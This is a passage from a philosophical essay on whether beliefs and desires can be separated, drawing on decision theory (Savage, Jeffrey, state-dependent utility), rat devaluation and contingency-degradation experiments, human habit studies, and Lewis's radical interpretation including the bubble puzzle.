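Economists can choose the probabilities by convention. Karni and Schmeidler propose choosing them so that, at a person's present wealth, a little extra money is worth the same in every state. This preserves Kenneth Arrow's result that a risk-averse investor will buy some of a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than a safe one's. But they add that these probabilities need not be what the investor believes and may change when she becomes richer. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* warns that ascribing the wrong beliefs can matter in insurance, where customers can affect their own risks, even if we have represented their preferences correctly.

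The 0.2 and 0.5 readings of the umbrella case seem to describe different beliefs, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature in different units. On the first reading, the woman thinks a dry day is more likely than a wet one, and on the second she doesn't. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers an account of when two representations of the same preferences are equivalent, and concludes that some, including some with state-dependent utilities, are not.

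### Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed an alternative to Savage's theory, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that it assigns both probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the swim could happen with or without the swimmer getting cramp. Savage's theory may require people to have preferences about impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory does not, because people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

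But in Jeffrey's theory, even a complete set of preferences usually leaves the probabilities open. If we give a proposition that is certain to be true a utility of 0, we can choose a number c and let:

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A))

U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A))

The new numbers represent the same preferences as long as 1 + cU(A) is positive for every proposition A. Suppose the woman thinks her train is equally likely to be on time, with a utility of 1, or late, with a utility of −1. If c is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the utilities become 2/3 and −2, which leaves her expected utility at 0. Under the new numbers, she is more confident that the train will be on time, but a delay would be worse for her.

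Here the weight is 1 + cU(A), so once we choose c, the original utilities determine every weight. This leaves fewer rivals than in the umbrella example, where we could choose each weight separately. In the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, an online essay that compares Savage with Jeffrey, one contributor mentions two ways to make the probabilities unique. One is to assume that utility is unbounded. If it has neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, because any other value would give some proposition a negative probability. The other is to treat a person's judgements about which propositions are more probable as basic, alongside her preferences. The first assumes a lot about a person's desires, and the second takes for granted some of the beliefs we were trying to find.

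### Interpreting the states of a machine

Savage and Jeffrey began with preferences, whereas Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with a physical system whose internal state changes when it receives an input. An *interpretation map* assigns each internal state probabilities for some hidden feature of the world, and it comes with a model of how that feature produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input the model allows, the new state maps to the probabilities that Bayes's rule requires.

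A system with finitely many states fails this test if any input could send it from any state to any other, because it then has only trivial interpretations. A system that passes may still have several non-equivalent interpretations.

One of their examples is a machine that stores the difference between the number of times it has received each of two inputs. We can interpret the inputs as heads and tails, and the machine as working out which of two biased coins is producing them. Suppose one coin lands heads three quarters of the time and the other one quarter. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so if the machine started with even odds, a difference of n maps to odds of 3ⁿ to 1. The same difference is equally consistent with odds of 4 × 3ⁿ to 1, if the machine started out favouring the first coin by 4 to 1, or with odds of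 2ⁿ to 1, if the coins land heads two thirds and one third of the time.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that the system's dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could do so. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) attributes the choice of map to the observer, not the system.

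Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals to the interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent earns rewards that depend on its actions and on a state it can't observe directly. A machine counts as solving one if its states map to beliefs that change by Bayes's rule and its outputs are always the best actions given those beliefs. The rewards exist only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

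The umbrella derivation applies here too, at least when the hidden state never changes. If we multiply the probability the machine assigns to each possible state by a weight, and divide the rewards in that state by the same weight, we get another consistent interpretation of the same machine, in which its beliefs still obey Bayes's rule and its actions are still optimal.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, permit attributing beliefs and a goal to a system if, given those beliefs, its behaviour is the best way to achieve the goal, which is always to succeed at least once. They prove that every system has such an attribution. For a deterministic system, there is always one in which the system believes that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success, so its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. They suspect that explaining a real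 agent in this way would rarely be useful, but they have no test yet for which attributions are better. They note that alternative attributions in Savage's and Bolker's theories differ only by fairly simple transformations, whereas those in their own theory can be very different in character.

One of their examples resembles the umbrella case. An agent's first step has a 0.9 probability of leading to success and situation X, and otherwise leads to failure and situation Y. The agent can't tell which has happened. In X it would need action A to succeed again, and in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. Since it wants only one success, it should choose B. We may say either that it is 90% sure it is in X but has nothing left to gain there, or that it is certain it is in Y.

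### Fixing the weights

Observed frequencies can help us choose between the umbrella readings only if we assume that the woman's probabilities match them. If it rains on a fifth of the days when her registers hold these numbers, she is well calibrated on the first reading and overestimates the chance of rain on the second. The assumption is a special case of the idea that people's beliefs are mostly true, but people misjudge risks, and Virgo and colleagues deliberately allow beliefs that are consistent but wrong. If she moved to a city where it rained on half of such days, she would be well calibrated on the second reading instead, although nothing in her brain had changed. We could use the frequencies from where she learned about the weather, but this would not help with events that happen only once.

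We could also ask her how likely rain is. If she says "20%", this supports the first reading, provided she is sincere and means what other people mean by it. Suppose she also says "20%" about drawing one particular card from five. On the second reading, she uses "20%" to mean a probability of 0.2 for cards but 0.5 for rain. That is a good reason to doubt the second reading, but it depends on a principle about how to interpret speech. Baccelli notes that economists who want to derive beliefs from choices exclude verbal reports, while the decision theorist Robert Nau thinks reports are the only way to learn a person's true probabilities.

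We can infer her probabilities from her bets only if the prize has the same value to her in every state, and we cannot use the same bets to show that it does. If we offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry, she will choose the second bet. On the first reading, this is because she thinks a dry day is four times as likely as a wet one. On the second, she thinks the two are equally likely, but money is worth only a quarter as much to her when it rains. Frank Ramsey tried to solve this problem by starting from an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli objects that assuming such an event exists amounts to assuming that the problem is already solved.

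Suppose we instead tell her the chance of rain is exactly 20%. On the first reading, she still takes the umbrella. On the second, taking it is now worth 3.6 and leaving it 4.0, so she leaves it. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses preferences of this kind, which depend on a hypothetical probability distribution, to derive probabilities and utilities together.

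*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that their system relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A later version, in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses preferences among lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as "rain, with an umbrella". All these methods assume she adopts the probabilities we give her. If she takes the umbrella after hearing "20%", someone who favours the second reading can say she still thinks the chance is 50%.

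In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) suggests a less direct method that uses a second uncertain event, the proxy, in which the person has no stake once she knows the original state. Suppose she thinks a warning light comes on with a probability of 0.6 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't. Bets on the light, settled separately for wet and dry days, reveal these two probabilities, because every prize in a given bet is worth the same fraction of its usual value. If she also thinks the light comes on 28% of the time overall, she must give rain a probability of 0.2. If her overall figure is 40%, she must give rain 0.5. We therefore need her overall figure, but we can't get it from ordinary bets on the light without knowing what the prizes are worth to her in each kind of weather.

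In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed another solution for cases in which people can influence which state occurs. Suppose the woman has a machine that raises the chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.4 at no cost. On the first reading, taking the umbrella is worth 5.6 with the machine on and 4.8 with it off, so she turns it on. On the second, the same weights turn the 0.4 chance of rain into about 0.73, and taking the umbrella is worth about 2.5 with the machine on and 3.0 with it off, so she leaves it off. The readings now disagree because Z depends on what she does. We could repair the second reading by adding a fondness for rain, but no fixed amount would work for every set of payoffs.

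Baccelli proves that if a person can influence the states in enough different ways, only one reading of this kind is possible. He assumes that exerting the influence is no burden to her, or always the same burden, and that the value of a state does not also depend on which act she chooses. He also shows that the method can work for people who cannot influence the states but do not maximise expected utility. For example, a cautious person might judge each act by whichever of several probability estimates makes it look worst, so the probabilities she uses vary with the act. Neither result helps with the woman at her front door, because she cannot change the weather and she maximises expected utility on both readings.

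## Experiments that separate beliefs from desires

A functionalist can experiment on the woman as well as watch her choose. Suppose she is hungry and walking to a bakery. If she reads that it has moved, she will walk to the new address. If a friend gives her a large lunch instead, she will stop looking for a bakery.

The two changes also affect the rest of her behaviour differently. Once she knows the new address, she can use it to buy bread, to meet someone there or to avoid the place. Losing her appetite changes what she does about any food, wherever she thinks it is. Beliefs and desires therefore seem to have different causes and effects, and a complete wiring diagram would show these differences. This is probably the strongest argument that a brain's causal structure determines which of its states are beliefs and which are desires.

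Someone who only observes behaviour has a harder task, because behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants (Bennett 1991, *How to read minds in behavior*). Psychologists have tried to get around this problem by changing what a rat knows and what it wants in separate steps.

### Two criteria

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for whether an animal's action results from a belief and a desire. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises the test as two criteria. An action meets the *belief criterion* if the animal shows that it knows how the action relates to the outcome. It meets the *desire criterion* if the animal shows that it in some way wants the outcome. Experimenters check the belief criterion by changing what the action causes, and the desire criterion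 by changing how good the outcome is.

Heyes and Dickinson wanted a strict test for beliefs and desires because people attribute them so readily, even to a sunflower that turns towards the light. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon that fails the test. The pigeon has learned that a small visual signal comes before food, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenters then withhold the food whenever the pigeon pecks. The pecking dies out because the signal no longer comes before food. Once the pigeon stops pecking, the food returns, and so does the pecking. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

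Two critics, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, suggest that such an animal sometimes gets food, and so might still believe that its action brings food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon starts pecking again because it has received food for *not* pecking. If it wanted food and knew what pecking did, getting that food would make it hold back. They conclude that it isn't acting on a belief about what pecking causes.

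They don't think any single experiment can settle such a question. If an animal's behaviour doesn't change, either the action does not depend on a belief and a desire, or the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

### Changing the value of a food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food, by pairing eating that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Next, they let the rats press the lever again, but it delivered nothing (an *extinction test*). Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others, and a later test showed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

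The lever has to deliver no food because a rat that received it could learn afresh that pressing now has an unpleasant result. When no food comes, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that the food is now unpleasant. A rat that had only learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have pressed as much as before.

The rats may have learned that the food leads to illness, which would be a new belief combined with an unchanged desire to be well. Or they may have come to dislike the food itself. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Balleine and Dickinson tested these explanations in the early 1990s. If the food becomes a signal for illness, one illness should be enough to reduce pressing. If the rat has to discover that it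 now dislikes the food, it should keep pressing until it has tasted the food again. In several experiments, only rats that had tasted sucrose again after the illness pressed less for it. Balleine and Dickinson call the rat's discovery that it dislikes the food *incentive learning*.

Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found a similar effect with thirst. Switching rats from hunger to thirst changed how they worked for sucrose solution only if they had previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson use this case to show how an experimenter who left out the earlier tasting would have wrongly concluded that the rats' actions didn't depend on their desires.

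The psychologist Robert Rescorla then found that a single illness could reduce responding even if the rats had not tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse. In the only session in which the sequence earned sucrose, the rats averaged 5.5 to 5.8 responses a minute on the first action and 6.5 to 6.9 on the second. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to affect how they valued the sucrose.

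In an extinction test the next day, all the average rates were below 3.5 responses a minute. The two groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats whose illness had been immediate performed the second action less often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced how often they performed the first action but didn't affect the second.

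These results are good evidence that the value of an outcome has its own causes and effects. They also complicate the idea that a rat has one desire for sucrose, stored in one place. The second action changed as if the illness had reduced that desire at once, while the first changed only after the rat tasted sucrose again.

### Changing what an action causes

To test the belief criterion, experimenters leave the food as attractive as before and change whether pressing makes a difference. They measure this difference by the probability of the outcome when the animal acts, minus its probability when the animal does not:

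ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets food on one in 20 lever presses, and the same food then also starts to arrive in one of every 20 seconds in which the rat does not press. A press is as likely to produce food as before, but ΔP has fallen to zero. This change, called *contingency degradation*, normally makes animals press less. However, the free food might simply distract them by drawing them to the place where it arrives. To test for this, *Role of the Perigenual Anterior Cingulate and Orbitofrontal Cortex in Contingency Learning* describes training an animal on two actions with different rewards and delivering only one of the rewards for free. The animal should then perform both actions less if it is merely distracted.

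Damage to different parts of the brain can affect one kind of sensitivity and spare the other. *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action* reports that animals became less sensitive to contingency degradation when experimenters temporarily silenced the lower part of the hippocampus, but not when they silenced the upper part. In other studies of rats, damage to hippocampal structures removed sensitivity to contingency degradation but left sensitivity to devaluation intact. Marmosets with damage to either of two frontal cortex areas also kept performing an action that had become pointless, although they had learned to work for juice normally.

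Other damage has the opposite effect. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), rats with damage to the insular cortex, which is involved in taste, learned to press levers and pull chains as well as healthy rats. After eating their fill of one food, they cut back less than healthy rats on the action that had earned it, but this difference appeared only when the test delivered no food. This suggests that they could still tell what a food was worth when they tasted it, but had trouble remembering its new value.

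Damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, gives a sharper contrast. After eating their fill of one of two foods, healthy rats cut back mainly on the lever that earned that food, while rats with this damage press less on both levers. Yet when one of the foods starts to arrive without a lever press, the damaged rats cut back selectively on the lever that earns it.

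Some evidence suggests that the planner alone can be impaired. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes people with persistent psychosis who remembered which action earned which outcome and rated the devalued outcome lower than before, but did not adjust their actions accordingly. Their ratings fell less than other people's, but this difference did not explain the impairment.

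A functionalist can therefore point to separate physical causes for what look like failures of knowledge, valuation and planning. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these causes were separate in the brain but unrelated to our division of the mind into beliefs, desires and planners.

### Habits

After long training, rats sometimes press a lever just as much for a food they no longer want as for one they still want. The usual explanation is that pressing has become a habit, triggered directly by the sight of the lever. For that one action, the rat resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner, which does the same thing whatever the agent desires. The devaluation test can therefore show whether a planner is indifferent, provided we already know which manipulation changes the desire.

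The effect of long training does not always appear even in animals, as *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* acknowledges, and it has been much harder to find in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five failures to produce habits through training, including attempts to repeat this result. Two later replications also found no effect of longer training. In each, most people in both the shorter- and longer-training groups kept pressing, and the researchers suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit.

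Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The evaluation of devaluation* that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three days, then told them that gold would now reduce their earnings. Both groups pressed much less for gold. In the one-day group, 31 students clearly adjusted, compared with 40 in the three-day group, so longer training seemed to make people more flexible. Students who rated gold as less unpleasant after the message also adjusted less. The correlation was modest (0.32), so lingering desire probably explains only some of the persistence.

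In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the effect of the action instead. When a shape appeared on a screen, participants could press a key once a second. During training, a press earned coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting earned nothing. In the test, a press still earned coins with a probability of 0.6, but waiting earned them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP went from 0.6 to −0.3. Participants had far more practice with one shape than with another. The table gives their average presses per second in each of the three experiments.

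| | Participants | Less practised shape: training | Test | More practised shape: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 50 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| **Experiment 2** | 57 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| **Experiment 3** | 147 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

Extra practice made almost no difference. The people who kept pressing tended to be those who still thought that pressing produced coins. Someone who presses for a worthless or pointless reward may therefore still want it, may still believe that pressing works, or may have a habit that depends on neither. The pressing looked the same in each case, so the experimenters needed separate ratings of pleasantness and causation to tell the cases apart.

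Some studies do report human habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people played a phone game in which they collected gold worth real money. After three or ten days, the warehouse for their gold filled up, so they could earn nothing more by playing, and playing had a small cost. Habits may also show up when people have to respond within about half a second, although *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that two tests of this idea gave different results.

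Reported beliefs can also differ from the knowledge that guides action. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found that patients understood the effects of their actions as well as healthy people did, but responded more when those effects were weak. This looks like a fault in the planner, but Molinero and colleagues object that responding carried no penalty and still made a reward more likely, so the patients may have been choosing sensibly. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex show the reverse pattern. *Reduced Glutamate Turnover in the Putamen Is Linked With Automatic Habits* cites earlier work finding that they are less aware of what their actions cause but can still adjust when those effects break down. We have to decide whether to identify their beliefs by what they report or by what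 they do.

### What the experiments exclude

We can now add similar influences to the two-register device. A camera sets m to the side where it last saw food, and illness after a meal changes v from +1 to −1. On the reading that exchanges belief and desire, m is the side where the device wants to be, and v is its belief about whether its controls are normal or crossed. Illness after a meal would then make the device believe that its controls were crossed, and no experience with steering would change that belief. We could still call v a belief, but it would never respond to evidence about whether it is true.

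The experiments also count against an indifferent planner. As with the device, we could keep such a planner by saying that illness changes the planner and not the desire. But then one taste of sucrose would have to rewrite the planner's instructions for an action the rat wasn't performing at the time. It seems simpler to say that the taste changed how much the rat wants sucrose.

Reversing the signs is harder to exclude. As a rough model, suppose a rat's tendency to press is the ΔP it believes multiplied by the value it places on the food. We can predict the same pressing if we reverse the value and add a planner that always picks the worse option, or if we reverse both the believed ΔP and the value and keep the planner rational.

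| | Plain reading | Self-defeating planner | Reversed belief and desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After training, the rat presses** | thinks pressing brings food, likes food | thinks pressing brings food, dislikes food | thinks pressing prevents food, dislikes food |
| **After illness, it presses less** | now dislikes food | now likes food | now likes food |
| **If food comes just as often without pressing, it presses less** | thinks pressing makes no difference | thinks pressing makes no difference | thinks pressing makes no difference |

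All three readings predict both experimental effects. They also predict the results of brain damage, because a lesion that stops the second factor from changing affects pressing in the same way whichever sign we give that factor.

We might object to the self-defeating reading because the rats also ate less of the food that had made them ill, and the students rated gold as unpleasant when it began to cost them money. On that reading, the rats leave food they like and the students call something they want unpleasant. The reading becomes less attractive each time it needs this reversal, whether in eating, pressing or speaking, but no result contradicts it if we apply the reversal everywhere.

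The experiments also don't prevent us from trading probability against utility. Suppose the rat isn't sure whether the lever still works, and pressing a dead lever costs it 1 unit of effort. On one reading, the odds that the lever works are 1:9 and a successful press is worth 18. On another, the odds are even and a successful press is worth 2. The rat presses on both readings. If illness devalues the food so that a successful press is worth a third as much, the rat stops on both. It also stops on both if it receives evidence more than twice as likely from a dead lever as from a working one, such as a run of presses that produce nothing.

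### Slow preferences

Armstrong's rule that preferences change more slowly than beliefs might narrow the possibilities further. In *Learning human preferences*, he suggests comparing how much information each module gets from observations. He doesn't require preferences to be fixed, as they might be in an ideal agent, because a single stray neuron or a shared patch of memory would then make the method fail.

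The rule that the faster-changing component is the belief fits these experiments poorly. Balleine and Dickinson's rats learned in one session that pressing produced sucrose, then lost interest in sucrose after one injection and one further taste. The students learned over one or three days which key produced gold, and a single message made the gold unwelcome. Under the rule, we might have to call the value of sucrose or gold a belief.

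That may be right for the students. They presumably wanted money throughout, and the message changed how they believed gold would affect their earnings. We can't explain the rats in quite the same way, because Balleine and Dickinson found evidence against the idea that the rats had simply learned that sucrose leads to illness. But someone could say that the rats learned from the second taste that sucrose is nasty, and that they had always wanted to avoid nasty tastes. The experiments show when the change happens and what causes it, but not whether to call the result a belief that sucrose tastes bad or a dislike of sucrose.

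Experimenters can measure whether one component of a brain changes more slowly than another but, as Armstrong accepts, they are assuming that the slower one holds the preferences. A functionalist following Lewis could reply that this assumption is part of what "desire" means. A botanist also needs a definition of "root" before identifying a plant's root, but which part is the root is still a fact about the plant.

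That is a good reply when only one component fits the definition. But we cannot use a rule about speed to distinguish a liking from a dislike, since in every column of the table the desire changes at the same moment and by the same amount. We would need a rule with a direction, for example that illness makes an animal like a food less. Armstrong is willing to use such rules, including that red faces and shouting indicate anger, that sudden changes of preference accompany personal crises, and that a particular piece of behaviour shows a bias. In his optimistic scenario, a few such rules are enough to isolate a person's preferences, but in his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that we cannot separate them even with many examples.

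Heyes and Dickinson's proposal already contains a rule with a direction, because it requires the belief and the desire to interact *rationally*. They defend this by asking how else we could distinguish a state with content from one without. For example, we could not tell whether a bee's "cognitive map" represents anything to the bee unless the map can guide behaviour that makes sense given what it represents. This is a serious objection to attributing beliefs that have no systematic connection with action, but the self-defeating rat's pressing depends on its beliefs and desires as systematically as a rational rat's does. It would respond correctly to both devaluation and contingency degradation, and only the rationality requirement excludes it.

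## Charity, rationality and simplicity as further constraints

Philosophers have long used principles like Heyes and Dickinson's rationality requirement to choose between interpretations that fit the same facts. With enough such principles, we might be able to use a wiring diagram to work out what the woman believes and wants. But we need to know where the principles come from, because if we simply choose them, we are partly choosing her beliefs and desires too.

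### Interpreting Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing else about him. We know how he moves, the history of every particle in his body, what would have happened if things had been different, and which patterns of cause and effect his inner states realise. From this, we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. The complete wiring diagram of the woman's brain would give us only part of this information about her, since it leaves out her past and her surroundings.

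Lewis isn't proposing a practical method. He wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones, and he assumes that they do so as far as anything does. He uses six principles, all taken from common sense:

- *Charity.* Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, in our opinion.
- *Rationalisation.* His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
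- *Truthfulness.* He tries to speak truly and expects the same of others. If a word in his language means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and he believes there is one when he hears it.
- *Generativity.* A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation.* Unless he has a reason to hide his beliefs, what he is disposed to say reveals them.
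- *Triangle.* His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to start with charity and rationalisation, treating Karl's speech as one more kind of behaviour. Once we know Karl's beliefs and desires, the other principles help us work out what he means.

Charity allows Karl to disagree with us. If his evidence was misleading, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis suggests that a single method of learning from experience should yield roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's from his. Likewise, a single set of basic values should roughly account for both our desires and his, once we allow for the difference in beliefs.

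Lewis states rationalisation in terms of decision theory. Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility according to the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. "Doing" means moving his body, so we can't start from the fact that he signed a cheque, because that already tells us something about his intentions.

### Back to the device

Suppose again that a sensor sets register m of the two-register device to the side the food is on. Charity excludes the reversed reading, because on that reading the device is always wrong about the food. Rationalisation excludes the self-defeating reading, on which the device is right about the food but always picks the side it likes less.

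The crossed-controls reading is harder to exclude. As long as v stays at +1, this reading gives the device a true belief that its controls are normal, and the device goes where it wants. It has a false belief only when v is −1. We therefore have to consider states the device may never enter. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) similarly corrects his own theory. He looks for a scheme that assigns attitudes to every physical state that Karl or others of his kind are or might have been in. The correct scheme is the one that best satisfies the principles overall. By this standard, the plain reading is better than the crossed-controls reading.

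The correction also allows exceptions. Lewis's example is a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective calculator, that state may have different effects, but we would still say that the number is in the register because of what the state does in other calculators of the same model.

Suppose a factory makes thousands of our devices and wires a motor backwards in one of them. If we consider that device alone, it seems to dislike food when v is +1, but if we consider it as one of its kind, it likes food and keeps going the wrong way. A device can therefore act against its own desires, but only if most others of its kind do not.

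Charity also limits how far we can trade probability against utility. If the woman with the umbrella has seen rain on a fifth of similar days, charity favours reading her as giving rain a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.5.

Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, point out that such arguments don't settle the matter if the same evidence can make more than one state of belief rational. They imagine that Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. A bold Karl concludes that the next one will be green, and looks for it because he loves green emeralds. A cautious Karl isn't sure, and looks for it partly because he also loves blue emeralds and thinks this one might be blue. The two have the same evidence and could be disposed to act in all the same ways, and many philosophers would call both reasonable.

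The same could be true of the woman. Suppose her evidence permits any probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.3. If we choose 0.3 instead of 0.2, we can keep her choices the same by reducing the value of having an umbrella in the rain from 8 to about 4.7. Charity has still narrowed the range a great deal.

Buchanan and Dogramaci conclude that evidence, behaviour and rationality do not determine what people believe. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis against critics who think his theory is only about evidence and behaviour. Lewis thought beliefs and desires were inner states that cause behaviour, so he could say that the bold and cautious Karls differ inside their heads. That is a fair reply when we are comparing two people, but it doesn't help us choose between 0.2 and 0.3 for the woman, because both are readings of the same head.

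### How rational is rational enough?

People have false beliefs and plan badly, so Lewis required Karl's attitudes to satisfy the principles only "for the most part, more or less". Elliott shows that Lewis repeatedly said the same in later writings and letters. On this view, common sense takes people to be more rational than not, but allows for many mistakes.

If we enforced the principles strictly, we would misread people. The woman at the chocolate auction may have an anchoring bias, or just a taste for naming prices close to numbers she has heard. Rationalisation favours the taste, because it would make her perfectly rational, but charity counts against it, because hardly anyone else has it. Lewis doesn't tell us how much irrationality to accept in order to avoid attributing a strange desire. He accepts that several compromises may be equally good, perhaps for a compulsive thief with confused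 desires, and that there is then no fact about which is right.

A rule that people get what they want more often than not would exclude a planner that always picks the worst option. Suppose, though, that a smoker tells her friends she wants to stop but smokes on nine days out of ten. Under the rule, she wants to smoke, and the tenth day is the mistake. Most of us think she might really want to stop and usually fail. To allow for this, we have to relax the rule in her case. To know how far, we need to know how good her planner is at getting her what she wants, which is one of the things we were trying to find out.

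Elliott thinks Lewis's later work offers a better account than the 1974 paper. In the later work, Lewis distinguishes principles of *fit*, which match the contents of mental states to their causal roles, from principles of *humanity*, which limit what people are likely to believe and want. Fit matters most, and humanity mainly breaks ties. The principles of humanity exclude, for example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud. They also exclude a basic desire that one's life be long if one was not born on a Monday, and last an even number of weeks if one was. Like Chalmers's uniformity clause, this last restriction excludes things for being gerrymandered.

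The principles of fit give us more evidence about the smoker, because they cover what she would do in many other situations. Perhaps she would throw her cigarettes away if she found them when she had no craving. But a reading fits only if her states cause the behaviour that would be rational given their contents, with some allowance for error, so we still need to know how much error to allow.

Elliott compares the principles of humanity to choosing a unit and a zero point for temperature. Many scales represent the same temperatures equally well until we choose them. If the comparison is exact, the principles are stipulations, and nothing about the woman makes one of the tied readings correct.

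Lewis gave a different answer in 1974. He thought that our common-sense theory of persons defines its terms and also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has something that more or less satisfies the principles. We therefore discover that people satisfy the principles, but we don't discover the principles themselves by studying brains. This answers the charge of stipulation well if the common meaning of "belief" and "desire" is precise enough to choose between readings, but the words "more or less" suggest that it often isn't.

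### The bubble puzzle

Even if we require an interpretation to make the agent perfectly rational, some absurd interpretations remain. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops an example from a brief argument in Lewis (1984). Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. We would naturally say he wants to be rich and believes hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

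On another reading, Karl believes he lives in a bubble a few hundred miles across, with only empty space outside it. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and wouldn't care about being rich in a normal one. Since he is almost certain he is in the bubble, he has just as good a reason to hit the seesaw.

This works for everything Karl could ever do. Suppose we sort possible worlds into groups, or *cells*, so that two worlds are in the same cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could take would distinguish them. A normal world and a bubble world that is identical within Karl's surroundings share a cell. Williams first uses Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives an act A the following value, where c stands for a cell and w for a world:

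V(A) = Σ P(c|A)V(c), where V(c) = Σ P(w|c)U(w)

We can therefore rearrange the probabilities and utilities within a cell freely, as long as its total probability and average utility stay the same. Suppose that, if Karl hits the seesaw, he gives a probability of 99% to being rich in a normal world, with a utility of 10, and 1% to the matching bubble world, with a utility of 0. The average utility is 9.9, and it stays 9.9 if we swap both the probabilities and the utilities of the two worlds. New evidence makes no difference, because it can rule out whole cells but cannot change the proportions within one.

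Williams found that this simple swap can fail in causal decision theory, which Lewis preferred. In that theory, an agent considers what his act would cause, not what it would be evidence for, so he uses the same probability for the bubble whatever he does. Suppose Karl started out equally likely to hit the seesaw or leave it alone. If we swap only the worlds in which he hits it, the bubble and the normal world each have a total probability of 0.5, and the value of hitting the seesaw falls from 9.9 to 5. But if we also swap the worlds in which he leaves it alone, the value returns to 9.9, so the puzzle remains in a slightly different form.

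Charity solves the puzzle if we already know what we believe ourselves, since we don't believe in the bubble and Karl has no more reason to believe in it than we do. But we could give the bubble reading to everyone, including the interpreters, and Karl's beliefs would still be like ours. Lewis responded by restricting the contents themselves, so that some things are less eligible than others for anyone to believe. Williams is sympathetic to this approach but thinks it is harder to carry out than people have realised.

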